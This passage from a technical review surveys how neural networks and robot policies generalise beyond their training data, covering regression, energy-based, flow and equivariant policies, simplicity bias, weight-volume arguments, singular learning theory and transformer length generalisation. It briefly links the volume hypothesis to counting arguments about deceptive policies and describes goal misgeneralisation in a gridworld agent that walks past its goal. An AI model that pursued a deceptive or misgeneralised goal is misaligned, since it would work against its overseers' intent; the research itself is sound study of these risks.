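The last policy succeeds because the rule is linear in its new input. Xu and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that a network extrapolates well when its architecture or inputs already contain the right non-linearity. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer networks produced higher powers and failed.

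### Drift towards a constant

An input can be unfamiliar even when its values are in the same range as the training data. For example, a sketch of a dog has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's output for unfamiliar images and texts tends to move towards a constant, which is often close to the best guess that ignores the input. This guess is the average of the training answers for a squared loss, and the frequency of each class in the training data for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

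The experiments used networks trained on eight datasets, with three loss functions and five training runs each. A simple classifier, trained to distinguish each test set from the training data, measured how unfamiliar the test set was. Its score ranged from 0.5, when it could not tell them apart, to 1. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the best constant. The outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero, because networks that also predicted the spread of the answers gave a larger spread for unfamiliar images, as the best constant requires.

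After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside these directions, so each layer passes on less of them and the signal weakens as it moves through the network. The output then comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues calculated what a trained network would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the constant output that minimises training loss.

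The pattern has exceptions. Images altered to fool a classifier produced larger features than ordinary images, and the outputs moved away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated rough texture as wrinkles. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images, because the unfamiliar test set of product reviews contained only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are often less confident about their mistakes, which would bring these outputs closer to the constant whether or not the reviews were unfamiliar.

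The directly trained braking policy in the previous section shows both straight-line continuation and drift to a constant. If the speed and slope are both twice their demonstrated values, the force doubles too. In a state perpendicular to the demonstration, the force is zero. If the policy had a bias, the force in that state would depend only on the bias.

How a network's output continues beyond its training data therefore depends on how the input differs from that data. A straight line is the better prediction when a few physical readings, such as speed or distance, go beyond their usual range in a direction the data cover. Drift to a constant is more likely when a deep network receives high-dimensional inputs of ordinary size but unfamiliar content. The theory in Kang and colleagues assumes inputs with a length of at most 1, so it does not cover a reading that grows without limit. Layer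 normalisation, which is standard in many modern networks, also affects the outcome because it rescales the features to a fixed size. A network that applies it just before the last layer has bounded outputs, so it cannot follow a sloping line forever.

A constant output can be a safe default if the output has the right form. In one experiment, a policy could assign a picture to one of ten classes or abstain, earning +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One version predicted the reward of each choice and took the choice with the highest prediction. Without any information about the picture, each class has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining, and this policy abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained to name the correct class almost never abstained, because abstaining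 was never the right answer in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the pictures became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues did not test robots and left imitation learning for later work. If the pattern carries over, a policy trained by regression will respond to a camera image unlike those it was trained on with roughly the average demonstrated action. This may be briefly harmless for a car that mostly drives straight. But if the demonstrators steered left half the time and right the other half, the average is an action none of them took.

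### A jump across a gap in the data

A robot has to drive round an obstacle, and *s* is its sideways position relative to the obstacle's centre. The demonstrator steers left (−1) whenever *s* is −0.2 or less, and right (+1) whenever *s* is 0.2 or more. There are no demonstrations in between.

A regression policy maps the observation directly to an action, usually with a squared loss. It is a continuous function of *s*, so it takes every value between −1 and 1 somewhere in the gap. If it crosses the gap in a straight line, the policy there is *a* = 5*s*, and at *s* = 0 the robot drives into the obstacle. More demonstrations near the centre would narrow the dangerous region but not remove it, and the policy would have to be steeper, with a slope of 100 for a gap 0.02 wide.

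An energy-based or "implicit" policy gives the network both the observation and a candidate action. The network outputs a number called the energy, and the policy takes the action with the lowest energy. For example, let

*E*(*s*, *a*) = −*a*² − (*s* − *c*)*a*,  with *a* between −1 and 1

The energy is lowest at one end of the range, +1 when *s* is greater than *c* and −1 when *s* is less. As *s* rises past *c*, the energy changes smoothly but the chosen action jumps from −1 to +1. Any *c* between −0.2 and 0.2 reproduces all the demonstrations, so the data do not determine which way the robot turns at *s* = 0.1, though either way takes it round the obstacle.

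In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained such networks by pairing each demonstrated action with randomly drawn alternatives and lowering its energy relative to theirs. They proved that a continuous energy function can represent jumps, and states with several correct actions, to any accuracy, in the sense that the chosen action is close to a correct action for the same state or a nearby one. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary accuracy, but it suits the obstacle case because the correct action for a slightly different position is still a good one.

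In their one-dimensional tests, energy-based networks switched sharply at jumps, while regression networks passed through the values in between. Past the ends of the data, the energy-based networks, too, often continued in straight lines. Changing the output form therefore matters most inside gaps in the data and may not prevent the error at *s* = 3 in the earlier example.

The difference was also large in some robot tasks. In a simulated task with an abrupt switch between two targets, energy-based policies trained on 2,000 demonstrations reached 95% success in up to 16 dimensions, and regression policies in up to 8. On a real robot that had to push a block into a slot with 1 mm of clearance, the energy-based policy had an average score of 83.3% and the regression policy 6.7%, over 60 trials each. On a simple simulated pushing task, however, regression scored 98.3% against 100% for the energy-based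 policy, and it did better on two of three variants of a kitchen benchmark.

Some of these comparisons also depended on other parts of the network. In a task that involved sweeping particles into a target zone, the energy-based policy led by up to 31 percentage points when both policies compressed the image the same way, but by only 7 points when each used the compression method that suited it best.

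### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several steps. Diffusion policies learn to remove noise added to demonstrated actions during training. Flow training mixes a demonstrated action *a* with noise *z* to form *x* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*, where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The network receives *x*, *t* and the observation and learns to predict *a* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted directions until *t* = 1.

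Suppose that at *s* = 0 a flow policy has learned to treat −1 and +1 as equally likely. The average direction can be calculated exactly as

*v* = [tanh(*tx*/(1 − *t*)²) − *x*]/(1 − *t*)

A positive starting value moves to +1 and a negative one to −1, so the robot picks a side at random. A value that starts at exactly zero stays there, and the robot steers into the obstacle.

Training does not force the policy to learn this, because no demonstration includes *s* = 0. The policy could instead learn a single action for each position, with the action changing steeply across the gap. For any fixed starting noise, an ordinary flow policy's action varies continuously with *s*, so it too must pass through intermediate values, though perhaps only within a very narrow range of *s*.

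Researchers have often attributed these policies' success to their ability to represent several correct actions. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 standard benchmarks. They gave the regression policies the same networks as the flow policies, with the noise and *t* set to zero. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which needed high precision. The two kinds of policy differed little on Push-T, where a robot can push a T-shaped block from either side. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

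They also checked whether the flow policies had learned several distinct actions. If they had, starting from zero noise or averaging many sampled actions should often produce a bad compromise, as it does at the obstacle. In Push-T, the policy scored 97% with random noise, 97% with zero noise and 95% with the average of 64 samples. In Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, it scored 80%, 78% and 76%. The sampled actions formed a single cluster even in states chosen because they were ambiguous.

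Pan and colleagues attribute this to the sparse data. A robot's observation contains so many numbers that two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation. Both kinds of policy can then fit the data by changing their actions steeply between states. The researchers also proved that following a flow for more steps adds little steepness when the actions for each observation form one cluster of a certain regular shape. If the cluster is a bell curve with a variance of 0.01, the policy can be at most 0.5% more sensitive to the observation than the flow field is. In their measurements, the regression policies were more sensitive than the flow policies.

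One experiment by Pan and colleagues is more consistent with the older explanation than they suggest. They removed all randomness from the Tool-Hang demonstrations by replacing them with successful runs of a flow policy that always started from zero noise. Flow's success rate fell from 78% to 72%, and regression's rose from 58% to 64%. They stress that a gap remained, but it shrank from 20 points to 8. Hidden ambiguity in the human demonstrations could explain part of that change, although the new demonstrations may also have been easier for other reasons.

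An experiment with a two-step policy tested whether a second prediction and noise during training improve success. The network first predicts an action from the observation. It then receives 0.9 times that action, together with the observation, and predicts the action again. During training, the second step receives a mixture of the demonstrated action and noise, so the network learns to correct imperfect first guesses. With one type of network, this policy succeeded in 74% of Tool-Hang runs, compared with 66% for a nine-step flow policy and 46% for a policy trained by regression. The success rate was 54% with noise but no second step, and 33% with a second step but no noise.

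The two-step policy learns to predict averages and does not represent a distribution of actions, so its success is evidence against the idea that flow policies need to represent one. It also did not predict held-out demonstrations noticeably better than regression. In another test, the researchers changed only the number of steps a trained flow policy took. Going from one step to three raised its success rate from 6% to 72%, while its error on held-out demonstrations stayed at about 0.09. That error is measured on states the demonstrators visited, but a robot that makes small mistakes soon reaches other states.

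Pan and colleagues therefore looked at slightly disturbed states. For each one, they found the nearest demonstrated states and measured how much of the predicted action could not be expressed as a combination of the actions taken there. This part was smaller for the flow and two-step policies than for regression. By this measure, the flow and two-step policies tend to stay closer to the kinds of action a demonstrator would take nearby when they make errors outside the data.

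The cause of this tendency is unknown. A linear version of the two-step policy, with a penalty on large weights, did not reproduce it. The toy experiments are also hard to reconcile with the robot results. A one-step policy trained with noise stayed closest to the permitted directions on two of the toy measures, but such policies generally did no better than regression on the robot tasks.

It is therefore unsafe to assume that a flow policy will pick a side of the obstacle. It probably will if the demonstrations contain both actions in nearly identical states, but if a clean gap separates the states for each action, it may go through the middle, much as a regression policy does. Pan and colleagues tested no energy-based policies, so their results do not directly overturn the scores that Florence and colleagues reported. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes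 a flow policy with an explicit energy function that runs about as fast as an ordinary flow policy and avoids the slow search of earlier energy-based policies.

### Symmetry that determines unseen actions

A policy π is equivariant to rotation if rotating the whole scene rotates the action by the same angle, that is, if π(*Rs*) = *R*π(*s*) for every rotation *R* and state *s*. If the architecture guarantees this equation, one demonstration also determines the actions in all rotated copies of the scene.

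Suppose an object lies at (1, 0) relative to a robot's gripper, and the demonstrator moves the gripper by (0.5, 0.2). Like the braking policy, an ordinary linear policy trained from zero weights does nothing in the perpendicular state, with the object at (0, 1). A linear policy that is equivariant to rotation must have the form

*a* = (*ps*₁ − *qs*₂, *qs*₁ + *ps*₂)

This policy has two parameters instead of four, and the demonstration sets them to *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2. When the object is at (0, 1), the policy outputs (−0.2, 0.5), which is the demonstrated movement rotated by 90 degrees.

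Neural networks can have the same property if their layers share weights in the right way. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, built it into two standard reinforcement-learning methods and found that robots could learn manipulation tasks from significantly less experience. SO(2) is the mathematical name for the rotations of a plane. In *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models* (2022), physical robots with similar networks learned several simple tasks from scratch within one or two hours.

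Diffusion policies can also be equivariant. In *EquiBot* (2024), every denoising step commutes with rotation, and the starting noise is equally likely in every direction. Rotating the scene therefore rotates the distribution of actions, although two runs with different noise may still produce different actions. *ET-SEED* (2024) does not require every step to be equivariant, which makes training easier. It reports that a few demonstrations are enough for the policy to handle unseen arrangements of objects.

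More recent designs mainly reduce the number of steps needed to produce an action. *EfficientFlow* (2025) reports higher success rates than an earlier equivariant diffusion policy, with far fewer steps. *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) extends flow policies to rotations in three dimensions and includes tests on real robots. Each method's developers ran these comparisons, so independent tests would make the size of the gains more certain.

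Even a correct symmetry can force a policy to take a bad action. The obstacle problem is unchanged by reflection, so a policy equivariant to reflection must satisfy π(−*s*) = −π(*s*). At *s* = 0 this gives π(0) = −π(0), so the action is zero and the robot hits the obstacle. Training cannot change this for a policy that outputs one action per state. A flow policy avoids the problem if it starts from random noise, because only the distribution of its actions has to be symmetric.

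A policy fails in a different way when its built-in symmetry does not hold for the task. Suppose the table slopes upwards in the direction (0, 1), and the demonstrator's sideways movement of 0.2 was a correction for the slope. When the object is at (0, 1), the correct movement is 0.5 towards it plus 0.2 uphill, which is (0, 0.7). The equivariant policy still outputs (−0.2, 0.5), because it rotates the whole movement, including the correction. This error does not show up in the training loss, because the policy fits its one demonstration perfectly.

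A second demonstration, with the object at (0, 1), would reveal the problem but not solve it. The best fit is *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, which is wrong by 0.14 in both states, so longer training cannot reduce the error. An ordinary linear policy would fit both demonstrations exactly.

The symmetry holds again if the policy also receives the uphill direction as an input that rotates with the scene. An equivariant linear policy then has four parameters, and the two demonstrations determine all four. The policy moves 0.5 towards the object and 0.2 uphill, wherever the object lies and whichever way the table slopes.

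## Networks with random weights, and the behaviours they favour before training

An equivariant architecture rules out some behaviours, but most architectures allow a vast number. The prior over functions gives the probability that random weights produce each of them. Researchers estimate it by drawing many sets of weights and counting how often each behaviour appears. They can then discard the draws that get the training data wrong and see which behaviours are common among the remaining draws.

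### An example with two weights

Suppose a policy receives two readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and acts when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is positive. Both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The training data contain one example, in which the policy should act at (1, 0).

The policy fits the data when *w*₁ is positive. It acts at (0, 1) when *w*₂ is positive, and at (1, 1) when *w*₁ + *w*₂ is positive. In half of the draws that fit the data, *w*₂ is also positive, so the policy acts in both states. In the other half, *w*₂ is negative, and the two weights are equally likely to have the larger magnitude. The policy then acts only at (1, 1) if *w*₁ has the larger magnitude, and in neither state if *w*₂ does. A policy that fits the data never acts only at (0, 1), because two positive weights cannot have a negative sum.

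Now add a constant to the score, drawn from the same bell curve. The probabilities among the draws that fit become:

| Behaviour in the untrained states | Two weights | Two weights and a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Act at both | 50% | 63.7% |
| Act only at (1, 1) | 25% | 16.7% |
| Act at neither | 25% | 16.7% |
| Act only at (0, 1) | 0% | 2.9% |

The constant pushes the score in the same direction in every state, so policies that always act become more common. The fourth behaviour is now possible, for example with two weights of −2 and a constant of 3, but few draws produce it. In this section, a behaviour is favoured if a large share of weight settings produces it.

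### A network with seven yes-or-no inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied the method to a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. As a policy, this network decides whether to act in each of 128 states, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible behaviours.

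The researchers drew up to 10 billion sets of weights. The frequencies of the behaviours closely followed Zipf's law, under which the *r*-th most common behaviour has a probability of 1/(*r* ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1.1% for the most common one. If all behaviours were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Extended to the rarest behaviours, the law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws are enough to check only about the first ten.

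The common behaviours were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each behaviour as a string of 128 ones and zeros and measured how far a standard compression method could shorten it. A policy that always acts gives 128 ones, which compress very well. The results agreed with a general bound from information theory,

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *K*(*f*) is the estimated description length of behaviour *f*, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. The bound means that a common behaviour must be simple. It allows a simple behaviour to be rare, and it does not prove that a given network favours any behaviour at all, which is why the random draws were necessary.

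The prior would also predict the results of training if training chose roughly at random among the weights that fit. Under that assumption, a theorem limits the average error rate ε on new inputs:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/*P*) + ln(2*m*/δ)]/(*m* − 1)

Here *P* is the probability that a random network fits all *m* training examples, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Suppose that *m* = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and *P* = 10⁻³⁰. The average error is then at most 8%, even though random search would never find a network that fits. If the networks gave random yes-or-no answers, *P* would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 51%, which is useless. The theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it gives no guarantee off-distribution.

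In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this simplicity bias causes good generalisation by weakening it. They used a network with ten layers of tanh units on the same 128 states. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. Raising the standard deviation to 8 made complex behaviours much more common. They trained both versions on 64 states until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the correct rule was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

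Even the version with the weaker bias gave the simplest behaviours about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Complex behaviours were still more likely in total, because the number of behaviours with description length *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. To offset this growth, each extra bit must make a behaviour about half as likely, as it nearly did in the first version.

The standard deviation also sets the starting point of gradient descent, which can change the result by itself, as it did for the braking policy. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the results without gradient descent, by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that behaviours at that level would fit the training data. The predictions reproduced the main trends in what both versions learned, so the prior probably explains much of the difference in this small problem.

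### The components responsible for simplicity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that simplicity bias comes from particular components and is not inherent in neural networks. They evaluated networks with random weights at regularly spaced inputs and measured the complexity of the outputs in three ways. The first splits the output into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by the strength of each wave. For example, an output with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 5 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2. The second does the same with polynomials, averaging their orders instead of frequencies, and the third measures how compressible the list of outputs is. The three measures were closely correlated.

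| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Number of units per layer | Tanh, sine and Gaussian activation functions |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | More layers |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the non-linear step. Residual connections kept complexity low for every activation function at any depth. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size.

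ReLU networks stayed simple whatever their depth and weight size, but the complexity of tanh networks rose sharply with both. This is because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten, and the shape of the curve stays the same. A tanh unit is nearly a straight line for small inputs but almost a switch for large ones, and several layers of switches can produce an output that jumps many times.

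Another network, built with no preference for low frequencies, produced outputs that looked like white noise when its weights were random. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

Similar effects appeared in GPT-2, an early language model. With random weights, it produced relatively repetitive text. The text was even more compressible with ReLU units, and less compressible with tanh or sine units.

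These tendencies carried over to trained networks. In one task, the label depended on the remainder when a sum of whole numbers was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but predicted well on new sums only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions predicted well in all three versions if the researchers multiplied the input of each unit by a suitable constant. The harder versions needed a larger constant.

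### Two cues that fit the same data

In another experiment by Teney and colleagues, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band. The network had to output a number proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour. Either cue was enough to fit the training data, as with the temperature and the hour in the heating log. In the test images, one cue was random.

Changing the constant in front of each tanh, sine or Gaussian unit changed which cue the networks followed, even with the same training data. With a small constant, they relied on the colour. They used the digit best with an intermediate constant and less well with a larger one.

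In a later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned the activation function itself. They represented it as a chain of straight segments with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to improve results on held-out data.

For image classification, the best activation functions found by starting from ReLU were close to the widely used GeLU and brought little improvement. The gains were larger for tasks with abrupt changes. On 16 tabular data sets, the learned functions closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees. On addition modulo 27, the learned function looked like a sine wave, and the network learned about ten times faster than with ReLU.

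In another version of the test, each training image combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which indicated the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely more on them. But the outer loop that optimised this function used images in which only the photograph was informative, so it had information that the training data lacked. With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the activation function may have changed which cue the network learned first more than which one it finally used.

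This later work measured complexity by how much the output changes along a line between two training examples. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object that such measures depend on the scale of a function's output as well as its complexity. The function 10*s* is as simple as *s*, but its output changes ten times as much. Their own measure divides a network's sensitivity to gradual changes in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. When they smoothed the activation functions of a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at about 0.31. A stronger simplicity bias was associated with better accuracy off-distribution but less resistance to images altered to fool the network.

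Some reinforcement learning designs deliberately use the same components to favour simple functions. SimBa, which Hojoon Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, standardises an agent's observations and combines residual connections with layer normalisation, so that larger networks keep this preference. Lee and colleagues reported that agents using SimBa with several standard algorithms needed less experience to learn. Faster learning in the training environment is not evidence about which of several goals such an agent would pursue elsewhere.

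### Does weight volume or gradient descent do the work?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, so gradient descent is likely to find one of them. Counting arguments about deceptive policies rely on a similar premise.

The policy with two weights and no constant shows how the two explanations can differ. The second reading is zero in the only training example, so gradient descent never changes *w*₂. If the loss keeps falling as the score rises but never reaches zero, then with enough training *w*₁ exceeds the absolute value of *w*₂, and the policy always acts at (1, 1). If training instead stops as soon as the policy acts at (1, 0), all runs that began with a negative *w*₁ end with *w*₁ barely above zero. In those runs, the action at (1, 1) depends on *w*₂ alone.

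| Behaviour in the untrained states | Random draws that fit | Training stopped at the first correct action | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Act only at (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Act at neither | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The length of training also mattered in experiments with image classifiers. Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew networks at random until they found some that fitted a few images, and concluded that these generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks with each method. The random networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly, and the trained ones 83.6%.

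However, both sets of weights had come from the range between −1 and 1, as in the work of Chiang and colleagues. Such large starting weights produce large scores, so as soon as a network classified all 16 images correctly, its loss was tiny and training almost stopped. With standard, smaller starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The random networks did about as well as before, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

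Peleg and Hein also found that greater width improved trained networks but had little effect on random ones, and they credit the improvement to gradient descent. Greater depth harmed both similarly, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. The effect of depth evidently depends on the setting, since Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing improves with depth in their simplified networks.

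Guessing is feasible only with very little data. A random yes-or-no rule fits 32 examples about once in 4 billion attempts. To study up to 600 training images, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, on networks whose weights were each +1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes further visits less likely. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

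According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in many models, typical weights with a low training loss generalised at least about as well as trained ones. Yang's group studied larger data sets than Peleg and Hein did. This may reconcile the two sets of results, because gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 600.

Another way to compare the explanations is to train a network many times and count how often each behaviour appears. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* did this with between 10,000 and a million trained networks. Mingard and colleagues cite such evidence that the frequencies after training match those from random sampling to first order. This is compatible with the gap that Peleg and Hein found, because the probabilities of individual behaviours span many orders of magnitude. Two methods can therefore broadly agree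 on which behaviours are common and still differ by several percentage points in accuracy. The image experiments tested new images of the same kind as the training images, so they do not show how well volume predicts behaviour off-distribution.

### Measuring the region around a trained network

Researchers can't survey all the weight settings that fit the data for a large network, but they can estimate how much of the region around the trained weights gives nearly the same loss. One measure of this is the local learning coefficient, λ, from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many weight settings produce the same behaviour. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that of the trained network. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network with a low λ is simple in the theory's sense, because this volume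 shrinks slowly.

In the heating controller, the loss (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² is less than ε in a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the log determined both weights, the region would be an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. λ is 1/2 everywhere on the line of perfect fits, for both "heat when it is cold" and "heat in the morning", so it can't predict which of these rules training will produce.

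λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how the weights are written (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026), so it can be used to compare networks written in different ways. But this means that doubling the temperature reading has no effect on λ, even though the doubling determined whether gradient descent from zero produced a policy that turned the heating on.

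*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes a measure that does depend on the scale of the weights. As EleutherAI describes it, the procedure starts from the trained weights, picks a random direction and finds how far the weights can move before the training loss (or, alternatively, the change in the network's outputs) exceeds a fixed limit. It repeats this in many directions and combines the distances, using the normal distribution from which the weights were drawn before training. The result estimates the probability that a random draw from that distribution would land in the region around the trained weights that stays within the limit.

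A few directions can dominate this average. In a small region, each direction contributes roughly in proportion to how far the region extends that way, raised to the power of the number of weights. With only 100 weights, a direction in which the region extends twice as far contributes about 10³⁰ times as much. A sample that misses the rare directions in which the region extends far will therefore underestimate the volume.

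The procedure also covers only the part of one region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small regions with similar generalisation can add up to a large volume. A small region around one network is therefore weak evidence that the network's behaviour is rare.

EleutherAI used the estimator to check the findings of *Neural Redshift*, with 100 random networks for each design. More layers and larger weights make the functions more complex, so they should have led to smaller volumes, but EleutherAI did not find this. Either the estimator or the assumption that complex functions occupy small regions could be wrong, so the result does not overturn the direct measurements of complexity.

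### Stages of learning in a gridworld

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Their theory describes an idealised learner that updates probabilities over all policies as it sees more episodes. After *n* episodes, this learner approximately prefers the policy with the lowest value of

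*nG* + λ ln *n*

where *G* is the regret, the difference between the policy's average return and the best possible one. A simple policy can therefore beat a better but more complex one at first. Suppose their coefficients are 28 and 126, and their regrets differ by 0.01. The complex policy wins once *n*/ln *n* exceeds 98/0.01 = 9,800, which happens at about 114,000 episodes. If the situations in which the policies differ become half as common, the difference in regret also halves, and the switch comes at about 243,000 episodes.

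Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse that had to reach cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese appeared in a random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with a basic policy-gradient method.

The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to take a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimated coefficient rose. The coefficient estimates for the three stages averaged 28, 126 and 329 over 25 training runs.

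If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would often have walked past the cheese to the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation may arise when a simpler policy with higher regret delays or prevents a better one. The stages also depended on the reward. When the researchers reduced the penalty for slow routes, some runs skipped the second stage.

The researchers estimated the coefficient by taking noisy gradient steps near the trained weights, with a force pulling the weights back, and measuring the average rise in regret. The estimate depends on the strength of the noise and of the pull, and it approximates the true coefficient only near a local minimum. The theory's main condition holds in deterministic environments but can fail when chance affects the outcome, and the relation between the idealised learner and gradient descent is still unknown.

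During the third stage, the estimated coefficient gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed. Two networks can therefore have different coefficients even if they behave almost identically in every state, so the coefficient depends on how the weights represent a policy as well as on what the policy does.

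## Transformers applying a learned rule to longer or unseen inputs

The random-weight networks in the previous section had a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, accepts sequences of varying length, so its weights also determine what it does with sequences longer than any in its training data. Length generalisation means that a rule learned on short sequences still gives the right answers on longer ones.

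### What a transformer computes

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a step in which a small network processes each position separately. The attention step computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from the vector at each position. Position *i* then receives an average of the values, with position *j* weighted in proportion to e^(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ), so values whose keys match the query count most. In most language models attention is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the vector at the last position.

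A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so some rules are easy to express for all lengths. For example, a single attention step can check whether a sequence of any length contains a 0. Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, a task known as parity, is harder. The obvious method goes through the sequence and flips its answer at each 1. This takes as many steps as there are tokens, but the number of layers is fixed.

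RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021, makes this difference precise. A RASP program has no loops, but it can apply a function to each token separately, or select earlier positions that meet a condition and average their values, as attention does. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) restricts the language further to RASP-L, in which each line needs at most one transformer layer. RASP-L programs work with small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. A transformer could learn position vectors that support halving for 20 tokens, but these would probably not work for 50.

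Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can express the rule at every length.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The underlying conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, so a behaviour counts as simple if its program is short. The conjecture concerns only behaviour, so the trained weights need not resemble the program.

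### Counting and copying

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on examples of every length up to a maximum. They placed the examples at random offsets to train every position vector. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right, and most results are medians over 20 runs.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
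| Counting | Yes | 50 | Near-perfect at 100 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Finding the most frequent token | Yes | 10 | 50% correct at 60 |
| Copying with only two symbols | None found | Various | Fails |
| Addition | None found | Various | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | Various | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

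In the counting task, the prompt "2 5 >" requires the output "2 3 4 5". The program repeats the first number, keeps adding one, and stops when it reaches the second number. The training data included numbers from the whole range, so only the length of the test sequences was new. When all training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all. A rule that stops after a fixed number of tokens also fits that data.

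The researchers tested what the models had learned by giving them random sequences of numbers. The models almost always added one to the latest number, whatever came before it. But models trained only on short sequences sometimes stopped too early, which probably explains most of their errors on long ones.

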